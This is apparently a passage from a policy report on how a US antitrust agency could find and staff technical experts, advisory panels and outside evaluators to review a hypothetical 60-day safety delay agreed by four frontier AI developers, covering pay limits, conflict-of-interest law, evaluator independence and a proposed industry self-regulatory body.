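Most federal specialists are on the General Schedule, a pay scale that stops at $197,200 in 2026. Agencies can pay a few senior scientists up to $228,000 under *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), issued by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office. Bonuses can't normally raise an employee's total pay above $253,100, the highest rate in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

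At OpenAI, stock awards alone average nearly six times that maximum across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. A few very large awards may pull up the average, so median pay is a better guide to what a mid-career engineer would give up. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a policy paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood from a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000, about twice the most an agency can usually offer.

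Federal hiring is also slow. In recent years it has averaged about 100 days from the day a manager confirms the need for a new employee to the employee's first day. The government's target is 80 days. If the Division started hiring on the day it received the notice, the expert would arrive about 40 days after the delay had ended, and a security clearance could take months more.

Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISSI could use more resources, partly to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in model testing, FedScoop reports. Several legal routes for such tours already exist.

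### The American routes

| Route | Who qualifies | How long | Who pays | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits | Up to two years, with an extension to four | The agency, the home institution or both | Whatever the agency assigns, within conflict rules |
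| Special government employee | Almost anyone, including someone who keeps a company job | Up to 130 days in any 365 | The agency by the day, or nobody | Advice or decisions, within conflict rules |
| Direct-hire or excepted appointment | Outside candidates with the right skills, usually US citizens | A fixed term or permanently | The agency | Anything the post allows |
| NIST guest researcher | Researchers with a project that NIST wants to host | As the agreement provides | Usually the home institution | No official decisions |
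| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists, and managers on leave from companies | One to two years | The agency, while company stock may keep vesting | Technology projects, with no policymaking |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the best way to borrow an academic. The agency can reimburse a university for the person's normal salary, even if it exceeds the federal ceiling, or the two can split the cost. The National Science Foundation has long used such assignments to bring in university scientists to help decide which research to fund. The Act does not cover staff of ordinary companies. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would probably need the agency to certify that it qualifies, which is a reason to settle the paperwork before a case arrives.

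A special government employee is usually a part-time expert. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) caps pay for outside experts at NIST, which houses CAISI, at $629.84 a day, or about $81,900 for the maximum 130 days. The law against outside pay for government work exempts special government employees, so a company may keep paying its engineer a full salary while the engineer spends half of each week at the agency. The main conflict-of-interest law still applies to these employees.

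OPM allows direct hiring for technical AI roles through 2028, which lets agencies skip much of the usual ranking of candidates. An excepted appointment also avoids most of the ordinary competition, and agencies can use one to recruit a particular person. Under either route, the expert becomes a regular employee and leaves the old job instead of taking leave from it. Neither route raises the pay ceiling by itself. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to let agency heads hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range, as the Pentagon already can in other fields. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki (2026).

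Guest researchers work at NIST without becoming federal employees. In December 2025, NIST's recruitment page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed them, along with ordinary hires and nonprofit partners, as ways for the testing centre to bring in experts on AI, cybersecurity and biology. Guest researchers can help build tests, but they are a poor choice for reading developers' confidential filings. The criminal laws on conflicts of interest and disclosure are written mainly for federal employees, so the agency would have to reproduce those protections in a contract.

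### The Tech Force and company stock

The US Tech Force is the newest route and the only one designed around technology companies. OPM announced it in December 2025 as a programme of about 1,000 engineers, most of them early in their careers. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that more than 100 managers were to come from about twenty companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. The managers take leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees. They don't have to sell their stock, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). Their companies guarantee them a job to return to, according to PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026).

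Technology companies typically grant employees stock that vests, meaning they receive it in instalments while they stay with the company. An employee who resigns to join the government usually forfeits the unvested stock. One who takes leave instead may keep receiving it, but section 209 of the federal criminal code prohibits outside pay for government service. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a March legal opinion, concluded that vesting during leave is generally lawful. It interprets section 209 as covering only payments with an intentional, direct link to the government work. Stock that was granted in 2024 and would vest the same way during parental leave doesn't have that link.

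The opinion depends on several conditions. A company should make any discretionary grants before it nominates someone, and new grants during the government job could be illegal. Staff on government leave shouldn't receive better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave. The Department considered only a large, publicly traded company with a diversified business, and it didn't examine executives' pay or stock in start-ups. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June and Anthropic in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), so the opinion fits their staff better now than when the Department wrote it.

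But OPM also asked the Department to assume that these employees would stay out of any matter affecting their company, and described their work as discrete technology projects. The opinion is therefore of little help to an agency that wants a Developer A engineer for their knowledge of Developer A's models.

Holding the stock creates a conflict of interest even when it is lawful. Suppose the engineer has a $3 million stock grant that vests evenly over three years, so $1 million vests during a one-year posting. The government salary might be $160,000, near the middle of the range for the same grade in NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the nuclear regulator's pay table for the Dallas area. The engineer would then receive about 86% of that year's income from the company. A 2% fall in its share price at the start of the posting would cost the engineer $60,000, more than a third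 of the government salary.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, defends the arrangement in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). He argues that agencies shut themselves off from most of the country's talent if they make people choose between a public and a private career, and that almost anyone worth recruiting has unvested compensation. The opinion binds the executive branch, and OPM plans more exchange programmes based on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Kupor also promised to keep former private-sector staff out of purchasing decisions. That safeguard is sensible for a programme about government software, but it wouldn't cover antitrust reviews, which aren't purchases.

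Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been a "no-go" in that administration. He doubted that recusal would be easy to manage. The watchdog group CREW has also raised a conflict at the top of the programme. Its *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026) points out that Kupor held shares in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner, and reported selling some in June.

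The early-career members have a milder conflict. Partner companies help them find private-sector jobs afterwards, according to OPM. A young engineer who hopes to join one of the four developers next year may be reluctant to embarrass it.

### Section 208 and the 60-day agreement

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main American conflict-of-interest law, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the employee knowingly has a financial interest. Taking part includes giving advice or helping with an investigation, so an employee can still break the law when someone else signs the decision. The maximum prison term is one year, or five years for a wilful violation.

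The interests of certain other people and organisations count as the employee's own. They include those of a spouse, a minor child, a current employer, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job. This matters a great deal for secondees, because an engineer who sells every share still has an employer. Here is how the law would apply to an engineer from Developer A at each stage of giving up ties to the company:

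| The engineer's position | Does section 208 prevent work on the review? |
|---|---|
| On leave from A, with stock vesting | Yes, because of the stock and because A is the employer |
| On leave from A, after giving up all stock | Yes, because A is still the employer |
| Resigned from A, with no stock but a promise of the old job | Yes, because of the arrangement for future employment |
| Resigned from A, with no stock and no promise | No, but a separate ethics rule usually requires a wait of a year |

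A separate rule covers the appearance of bias. For a year after leaving an employer, an agency employee should normally stay out of any case in which that employer is a party, unless the agency decides that its need for the employee outweighs doubts about their impartiality. A large special payment on departure can extend this period to two years.

An employee who recuses takes no part in the matter. Recusal works well in an agency with many cases and many specialists, but it works badly here because the four developers have made one agreement. The engineer can't recuse from Developer A's part and review the other three developers' parts, since stopping the agreement would affect A as well. An engineer on leave from a fifth developer has a similar problem, because that company could gain customers during the 60 days and so also has a financial interest in the outcome.

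An employee can disclose the interest and ask for a waiver before starting work. To grant it, the official who made the appointment must state in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. An official might reasonably write that about $20,000 of shares, but would find it hard to write about a $3 million grant and a guaranteed job. Anyone, including the lawyers suing the developers, can ask for a copy of the waiver. Advisory committee members can get a more generous kind of waiver. Holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares generally need no waiver in a case like this.

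**Divestment.** Selling the shares removes the interest they create. Regular employees can postpone the tax on the gain if an ethics office has required the sale, but special government employees can't. Unvested stock can't be sold, and even vested stock may take time to sell. On Anthropic's first day of trading, staff could sell 10% of their shares (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Salvador and colleagues count the loss of company equity among the main reasons AI experts avoid government work. They are probably right, so any rule strict enough for this review will discourage some of the best applicants.

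Section 208 doesn't prevent a secondee from teaching the agency's staff how to elicit a model's abilities, because general work like this isn't a particular matter. Writing a testing standard may be one if the standard would apply to only five or six developers, because the law also covers matters that focus on a small, identifiable group. An ethics lawyer should review that kind of task before the secondee starts.

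### What secondees take back with them

Another criminal law, section 207, limits what people may do after they leave the government. They may never represent someone else before the government in a case with named parties that they worked on substantially. For two years, they may not do so in cases that were merely under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year after leaving.

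These limits cover only contact with the government, so a secondee could return to Developer A and help its lawyers prepare for the same case, as long as the secondee didn't contact officials or appear before them. The secondee could also return to product work after reading Developer B's launch plans. The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure, so it wouldn't stop the secondee from keeping those plans in mind when Developer A chooses its release date.

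An agency can reduce this risk by withholding rivals' plans from every secondee who expects to return to a developer. It can also require secondees, as a condition of the posting, to stay out of release planning until every unreleased model they learned about is on sale. This restriction might last a few months for the 60-day agreement, but it could last much longer for a planning tool that rivals haven't worked out, so it is safer not to show secondees the tool.

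### How UK AISI recruits

UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff without matching the developers' pay. It has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, often on fixed-term contracts of a few years, and it can take people on secondment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff who left a company to join have weaker ties to it than staff on leave would, although they may still own its shares.

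Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department decides whether they should sell an investment or stay out of a decision. In 2023, when the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the body that became UK AISI, it announced that Hogarth would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This flexible approach suits an institute that advises and tests, but it would need to be stricter if the Competition and Markets Authority relied on UK AISI's results to fine a developer.

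The British rules on jobs after government also have a gap, because they have traditionally exempted secondees who return to the organisation that lent them and stay there for two years. This exemption makes sense for a university lecturer, but a reviewer should worry most about an engineer who returns to a frontier developer.

CAISSI could copy UK AISI's fixed-term posts more easily than it could match UK AISI's reputation. Engineers who accept a pay cut want to work with good colleagues on something that lasts, and CAISSI can't easily promise that after this year's turnover.

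### Research on moves between regulators and industry

Economists have two main theories about regulators who later work in industry, and there is evidence for both. The regulators may go easy on companies that could hire them, or they may work harder to show future employers how good they are.

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, largely supported the second theory. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defend such cases generally got tougher outcomes than other lawyers, on measures such as the damages collected. There were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

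Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them than to other applicants. The examiners were also more generous to other companies that might have hired them, especially when those companies were recruiting. The additional patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

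Post-employment limits can have side effects too. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used federal payroll records to study a restriction that applies only above a certain salary. They found that unusually many employees were paid just below the threshold. They estimated that, in the agencies where this effect was concentrated, 32% of regulators gave up about 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. Those regulators also issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less to follow.

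None of these studies followed people on leave from a company under review, so their evidence about secondees is indirect. The patent study is probably the closest, since a secondee already knows who the next employer will be. The incentive to impress other employers, which seems to have made the financial lawyers tougher, is weaker for someone with a guaranteed job. An agency can still get the benefit found in the lawyers' study by hiring people who have cut their ties to a company and will later look for work on an open market. It should also have a colleague repeat these hires' most important tests, since patent examiners made most of their decisions with little supervision.

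### Safer places to find experts

An agency can avoid the worst conflicts by borrowing from organisations that don't sell frontier models, though few of these are completely independent.

| Source | What they offer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Statistics, test design, biology and cybersecurity | Company grants, free computing time, consulting work and shares |
| National laboratories | Knowledge of weapons, and often existing clearances | The laboratory's own partnerships with developers |
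| Nonprofit evaluators | Recent practice at eliciting frontier models | Dependence on developers for access, and any part in designing the agreed test |
| Retired or former company staff | Knowledge of how developers train models and plan launches | Remaining shares, confidentiality agreements and how long ago they left |

For the 60-day agreement, the agency most needs someone who can spend a few days trying to raise a model's score. Nonprofit evaluators are the best source, because they do this regularly and usually have no stake in which developer launches first. But they need the developers' cooperation for their next project, so they might hesitate to accuse one of testing badly. A university statistician, who would face much less of that pressure, could check the uncertainty in the results.

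Former company staff can judge whether a developer's explanation of its own training process is plausible, which outsiders can't do. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly. At the latest rate estimated by METR, the length of task that models can handle grows about tenfold in a year. Someone who retired two years ago may still recognise a suspicious internal memo but would need practice before testing a current model.

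### Work for secondees and work for permanent officials

A secondee from a developer can teach elicitation, explain how companies usually run tests, and help build practice environments. The secondee should do this work before a notice arrives and shouldn't see any of the four developers' filings. If they have no disqualifying interest, experts from universities, laboratories and nonprofits can also test the models, look for faults in the developers' evidence, and write an assessment that the developers can challenge.

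Permanent officials should keep these tasks:

- deciding, before anyone sees the results, which findings would count against the agreement;
- holding the file that contains all four developers' release dates;
- negotiating with the developers over milder measures;
- combining the estimate of danger with the estimate of harm to customers;
- recommending whether to go to court, and signing the decision.

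The last three involve judgements about how much risk the public should bear, and an official should be answerable for those judgements after the secondee has gone. An antitrust case can also last for years, and a court will want to hear from someone who can explain the government's tests. If the tester has returned to a university or joined a developer by then, a permanent specialist has to be able to rerun the tests from the notes. The agency should therefore assign a permanent specialist to work beside each secondee from the first day.

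## Advisory panels and outside evaluators

An agency can also use experts who aren't on its staff. An advisory panel is a group of outsiders who meet a few times a year to answer the agency's questions. Its members don't demand documents, run tests or sign decisions. An outside evaluator, such as METR, is an organisation that tests AI models and can spend weeks on a single one. For the 60-day agreement, a panel could judge whether the cyber-attack test is sensible, and an evaluator could check whether Developer A ran it properly.

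### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

American advisory panels generally have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers a group that a federal agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. The agency has to write a charter, file it with Congress and normally renew it every two years. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and no special interest may inappropriately influence the advice.

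A panel on frontier AI is hard to balance. Developers, smaller competitors, customers and security researchers all have a claim to a seat, but someone who represents Developer B shouldn't see Developer A's planning tool. The agency could give the seats to people who don't represent a company and hear from the companies as witnesses.

The agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend and submit a written statement. A federal official approves the agenda and attends the meeting. The panel keeps detailed minutes, and the public can inspect its reports, drafts and working papers unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies.

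The head of the agency can close all or part of a meeting by giving a reason in writing. The permitted reasons include classified information, trade secrets, confidential business information and anything another statute keeps secret. These reasons would cover most of what Developer A submitted about its attack on the copy of a hospital network. They fit the agency's own test results less well, and so do the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

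Timing is the bigger problem. Government-wide rules generally allow 30 days for the agency head to consider a request to close a meeting, and the 15-day notice comes after that. A panel that made the request on the first day of the 60-day agreement would meet on about day 45. Agencies can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances, but must explain why. The notice can also leak information. If the agency announced a closed session on an unreleased model's cyber abilities, rivals, investors and attackers would learn that the agency thought those abilities needed discussion.

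There are several lawful ways around these rules:

- The agency can consult experts one at a time, because the Act covers only group advice.
- A subcommittee can usually prepare material in private if the full panel debates it before any advice reaches the agency.
- A contractor can convene its own experts. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a panel assembled by a contractor for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was outside the Act.
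- The National Academies, which advise the government on science, can deliberate in private under lighter rules, though their studies often take a year or more.

Each shortcut gives up some of the openness that makes a panel's advice credible. For a secret finding, the best one is probably for the agency to retain two or three experts in advance and show each the evidence separately. A standing panel could spend its public meetings on how to test models in general, which doesn't require confidential information.

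Panels are also easy to abolish, so an agency that relied on one for its technical judgement could lose that expertise suddenly. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Under rules from March 2025, the European Commission selects up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. They must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert publicly declares their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission must also consider geography and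 gender, and most of the seats are for Europeans, which excludes many of the people who have tested frontier models.

The EU panel can raise a danger that nobody asked about, whereas an American panel works through an agenda that an official has approved. If the EU panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. The Commission doesn't have to act on either an alert or a request.

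The panel has little track record. The Commission took applications for it between June and September 2025, and an alert could not lead to a compulsory evaluation until the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The panel's remit is also limited to the danger from a model, so it could warn that one of the four delayed models was dangerous but has no role in deciding whether the delay restricts competition.

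### What FDA committees show about votes and money

The FDA has used outside committees for decades, and researchers have studied their votes closely. The committees review evidence on a drug, usually in public, and vote on questions the agency has written. The FDA then makes its own decision.

Daval and colleagues (2023) compared the votes of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions, which matched the votes 88% of the time. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported, but turned down only 67% of those that a committee had opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often, in 22% of decisions from 2008 to 2015. In about three-quarters of those disagreements the FDA was stricter than its advisers, the opposite of the pattern in the later study. Timing may explain part of the difference,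 since the FDA can reject a drug at first and approve it later.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the agency. Both groups review the same trials, and FDA staff choose which drugs go to a committee and what to ask. The FDA has also been consulting the committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

An advisory committee's public vote can matter even when the agency goes on to approve the product, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten members of an FDA advisory committee voted against accepting the company's single positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on the separate ground that it cleared a protein from the brain, and three committee members resigned. The vote still gave doctors and insurers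 a public reason to doubt the drug. A panel that voted on an AI agreement in closed session would not have this effect.

Many committee members have had financial ties to drug companies. Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. In 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, yet only 1% of advisers recused themselves. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made most votes somewhat less favourable to the drug but would not have changed any majority.

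Pham-Kanter (2014) examined individual votes by nearly 1,400 FDA advisory committee members over 15 years. Members whose only financial tie was to the company that made the drug voted in the company's favor about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members in general. Those who sat on that company's advisory board did so 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

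That last result may not apply to a safety agreement. A drug company's rivals often lose when its drug wins approval, so an adviser paid by several companies has reasons both to support and to oppose it. The four developers in the 60-day agreement all want it approved, so if a professor had research grants from all of them, each grant would be a reason to approve it.

Companies can also pay panel members after their service ends. In a 2018 investigation for *Science*, Piller traced 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs that it went on to approve. Of these, 40 later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. An AI agency could ask panel members to accept no payments from developers for a period after they serve, though some good candidates would refuse.

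### What outside evaluators need

An advisory panel that meets for a day can't find out whether a developer tested its model badly. Outside evaluators can do this only if they have three things that developers mostly control.

Evaluators need access to the model's written reasoning, the logs of the developer's own tests, and a version of the model without safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time to try several approaches, and time is often short. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), competitive pressure led OpenAI to cut its testing before release. More time for outside testing is one of the more obvious benefits a joint delay could bring, so a reviewer should ask whether the four developers plan to let outsiders test their models during the 60 days.

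Developers usually give evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement, and some keep a veto over what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did for METR's review of its risk report. Even an unused veto makes a report harder to trust, because readers can't tell how much the evaluators softened it to avoid a veto. An agency's contract should let the evaluator report everything to the agency without the developer's consent. The agency can then decide what to keep from the public.

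METR is funded mainly by donations and doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Commercial testers depend on fees, and a company with only five possible customers will be reluctant to tell one of them that a test was worthless.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants themselves polluted less. The researchers made these changes together,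 so we can't tell which had the most effect, but an agency could copy the whole arrangement. The four developers would pay into a fund, the agency would choose the tester, and a second tester would repeat some of the runs.

Federal contracting rules also require an agency to look for conflicts in an organisation's other work. An evaluator that helped the developers design their cyber-attack test would be assessing its own work. One that wrote the agency's testing standard could have written it to suit its own methods. An evaluator that saw Developer A's secrets on another job may have an unfair advantage over other bidders. The agency has to avoid, neutralise or mitigate such conflicts before it awards the contract, which is difficult when so few organisations can do the job.

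Demand for outside evaluators may soon rise. In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House commitment that relies partly on independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the companies hire the leading evaluators for those audits, an agency will struggle to find one that isn't working for a developer.

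Evaluators can make serious mistakes. An outside partner built the cyber evaluations in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. An agency therefore needs at least one person who can check a contractor's work.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

Another part of the government may also be investigating the evaluator that the reviewing agency wants to hire. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

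It is unclear whether the FTC is investigating METR itself. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the FTC as investigating the leading developers and "a prominent safety watchdog". *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports more narrowly, citing CBS News, that the FTC planned to request information from METR. An organisation can receive such a request as a witness without being suspected of an offence.

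The FTC sent its first formal demands, to OpenAI and Anthropic, on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A person familiar with the inquiry said it focused on consumer protection and that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). At that point, more organisations were due to receive demands, and the FTC had not confirmed sending one to METR.

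The FTC hasn't explained its interest in METR, which sells nothing to consumers. One innocent possibility is that METR has useful evidence, because it has tested the companies' models and read their internal documents. Any unpublished notes from that work could help the FTC determine whether companies misled the public about safety.

An open investigation doesn't by itself bar an organisation from federal contracts. To suspend a contractor, an agency needs adequate evidence of misconduct and a finding that it must act at once to protect the government. The Antitrust Division could therefore hire METR for the 60-day agreement while the FTC's inquiry continued. There are still good reasons to be careful:

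- METR would have a motive to please the government. If it found that the developers had tested badly, their lawyers would tell the court that it was seeking favour with its investigators.
- Developers might give METR less access if they thought the FTC could obtain its notes. That would hurt all of METR's work as well as the review.
- Other evaluators might decide that publishing a critical report, or even a reassuring one, attracts subpoenas.

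The FTC could reduce the damage by saying whether METR is a suspect or a witness. If it doesn't, the Division should hire a second evaluator outside the inquiry, have both evaluators test the same model, and disclose the investigation to the developers and the court. If the FTC were the reviewing agency, as it could be under existing law, it should separate the staff who manage the evaluator's contract from the staff who investigate the evaluator. Both groups would still report to the same chairman, so the FTC would do better to let the Division or the Commerce Department's testing centre choose the evaluator.

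### A self-regulatory body for AI developers

Several proposals would put much of the expertise in a private body funded by the developers. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage has to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees cover its entire budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

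Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body for frontier AI on 14 July. Independent technical experts would review models, and industry funding would pay for talent and computing power, according to Claims Journal (2026). The body would develop its tests with government agencies and the national laboratories. Nguyen and Tabassi, former AI officials at the NSA and NIST, write with Duffy that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days. The SEC would oversee the new body under that proposal, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

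Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed design. Staff would earn market pay, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year for a strong AI engineer. The entire $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre (called CAISI in July) would pay for ten such engineers. Developers would lend researchers to the committees that draft rules, while permanent staff tested models and audited companies. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. Thomas would build a government supervisor out of CAISI to approve the rules and hear appeals.

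The body's staff would test frontier models every week and have a legal right to examine them. They could tell the Antitrust Division within days whether a score of 70 means a real increase in danger. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same pay and funding, but doubts that it ever would.

An obvious objection is that the companies would be judging their own agreements. To address this, Thomas proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But on a board with that split, the industry members would need only two of the 12 independent members to win a vote. Under Thomas's appointment rules, a majority of the industry members would also have to approve each new independent member, so they could block anyone they expected to be difficult.

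Thomas also argues that members will want the body to enforce its rules because each wants its rivals scrutinised. This is persuasive when one developer breaks a safety rule that the others have followed. It doesn't work for a joint delay that benefits all the members at customers' expense, because nobody inside the body has a reason to complain.

The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, supports the objection. The association was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar in the early 1990s. Two finance professors, Christie and Schultz (1994), studied 100 heavily traded stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of them, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The association had not stopped the practice. The Justice Department sued 24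 of the firms in 1996, and the SEC rebuked the association. The professors found the pattern in trading data that outsiders could study, but no similar data exists for unreleased AI models.

Thomas estimates that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so the four developers in the 60-day agreement could be a third of them. Thomas thinks small numbers would make public oversight easier, which may be true, but they also make collusion easier. Thomas would start by requiring membership of any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that line, so a company could build a frontier model without having to join.

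Other critics doubt that government supervision can be both strong and light. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the Constitution requires public officials to keep control of a private regulator that can bind unwilling companies. Strict control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues from the record of financial regulation that a private regulator could be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

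The outside body closest to being set up would have no government supervisor. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to launch the body without it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. Rivals who write common rules for releasing models are making a safety agreement, so the body might itself need review before it could help review other agreements.

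Thomas suggests a quicker route to government involvement. The President could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which protects participants from antitrust liability. But the Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The Antitrust Division would then need the same engineers and economists to compare the 60-day delay with early access for defenders. A permanent exemption for the body's rules would only move that work to whichever agency supervised the body.

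### Which questions to send outside

A panel is best at general questions that it can debate in public and that will come up in many cases, while a contractor is best at narrow questions with a measurable answer. Some questions about the 60-day agreement don't suit either a panel or a contractor.

| Question | Send it to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of test shows that a model gives attackers real help? | Panel | The answer applies to every agreement, and experts can debate it without secrets |
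| How long do hospitals need to install an urgent repair? | Panel | Members from different fields can correct one another |
| Were the agency's past forecasts any good? | Panel | Outsiders have less reason to defend old decisions |
| Can a few days' work raise Developer A's score? | Contractor | It takes practice, equipment and access to the model |
| Does the model succeed on tasks that its developer has never seen? | Contractor | Someone has to build the tasks and keep them secret |
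| Why did the developers choose a threshold of 70? | Neither | It depends on internal messages, which only officials can demand |
| Could a foreign laboratory already match the delayed models? | Neither | The answer may be classified and belongs with an intelligence agency |
| Is the reduction in risk worth the wait? | Neither | It is a public choice, and an official has to answer for it |

The agency should ask questions whose answers could count against the agreement as well as for it. If asked "Is this delay a reasonable precaution?", almost any group of safety experts is likely to say yes out of politeness. The agency would learn more by asking a panel what score a competent criminal's own tools would get on the same test as the AI system, and asking the contractor to measure it.

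## Team size, deadlines and cost

An agency that contracts out its testing still needs its own staff to choose the questions, interpret the answers and reach a decision. It also needs them quickly, because the July bill lets developers start a delay on the day they file. Eight people could probably review the 60-day agreement in a month, but keeping eight suitable people available whenever a notice arrives is harder and more expensive.

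### Who does what

The review needs people in six roles. The illustrative hours in this table total 1,200 for one notice, not counting work on any court case.

| Role | What they produce | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead and a second tester | A judgement on whether the test tracks the danger, and the score they reached with their own prompts and tools | 300 |
| Domain specialist, here in cyber-attacks | An estimate of how much the model helps an attacker and how many repairs defenders can make in 60 days | 150 |
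| Security engineer | Confirmation that the developers tested the model the agreement covers and handed over complete logs | 150 |
| Economist and an assistant | Each developer's likely release date without the agreement, the cost to customers and the milder options | 300 |
| Competition lawyer | Demands for evidence, an assessment of the companies' purpose and a draft case for an injunction | 150 |
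| Records and security officer | A log of who opened each part of the file, and a public version of the decision if the law allows one | 150 |

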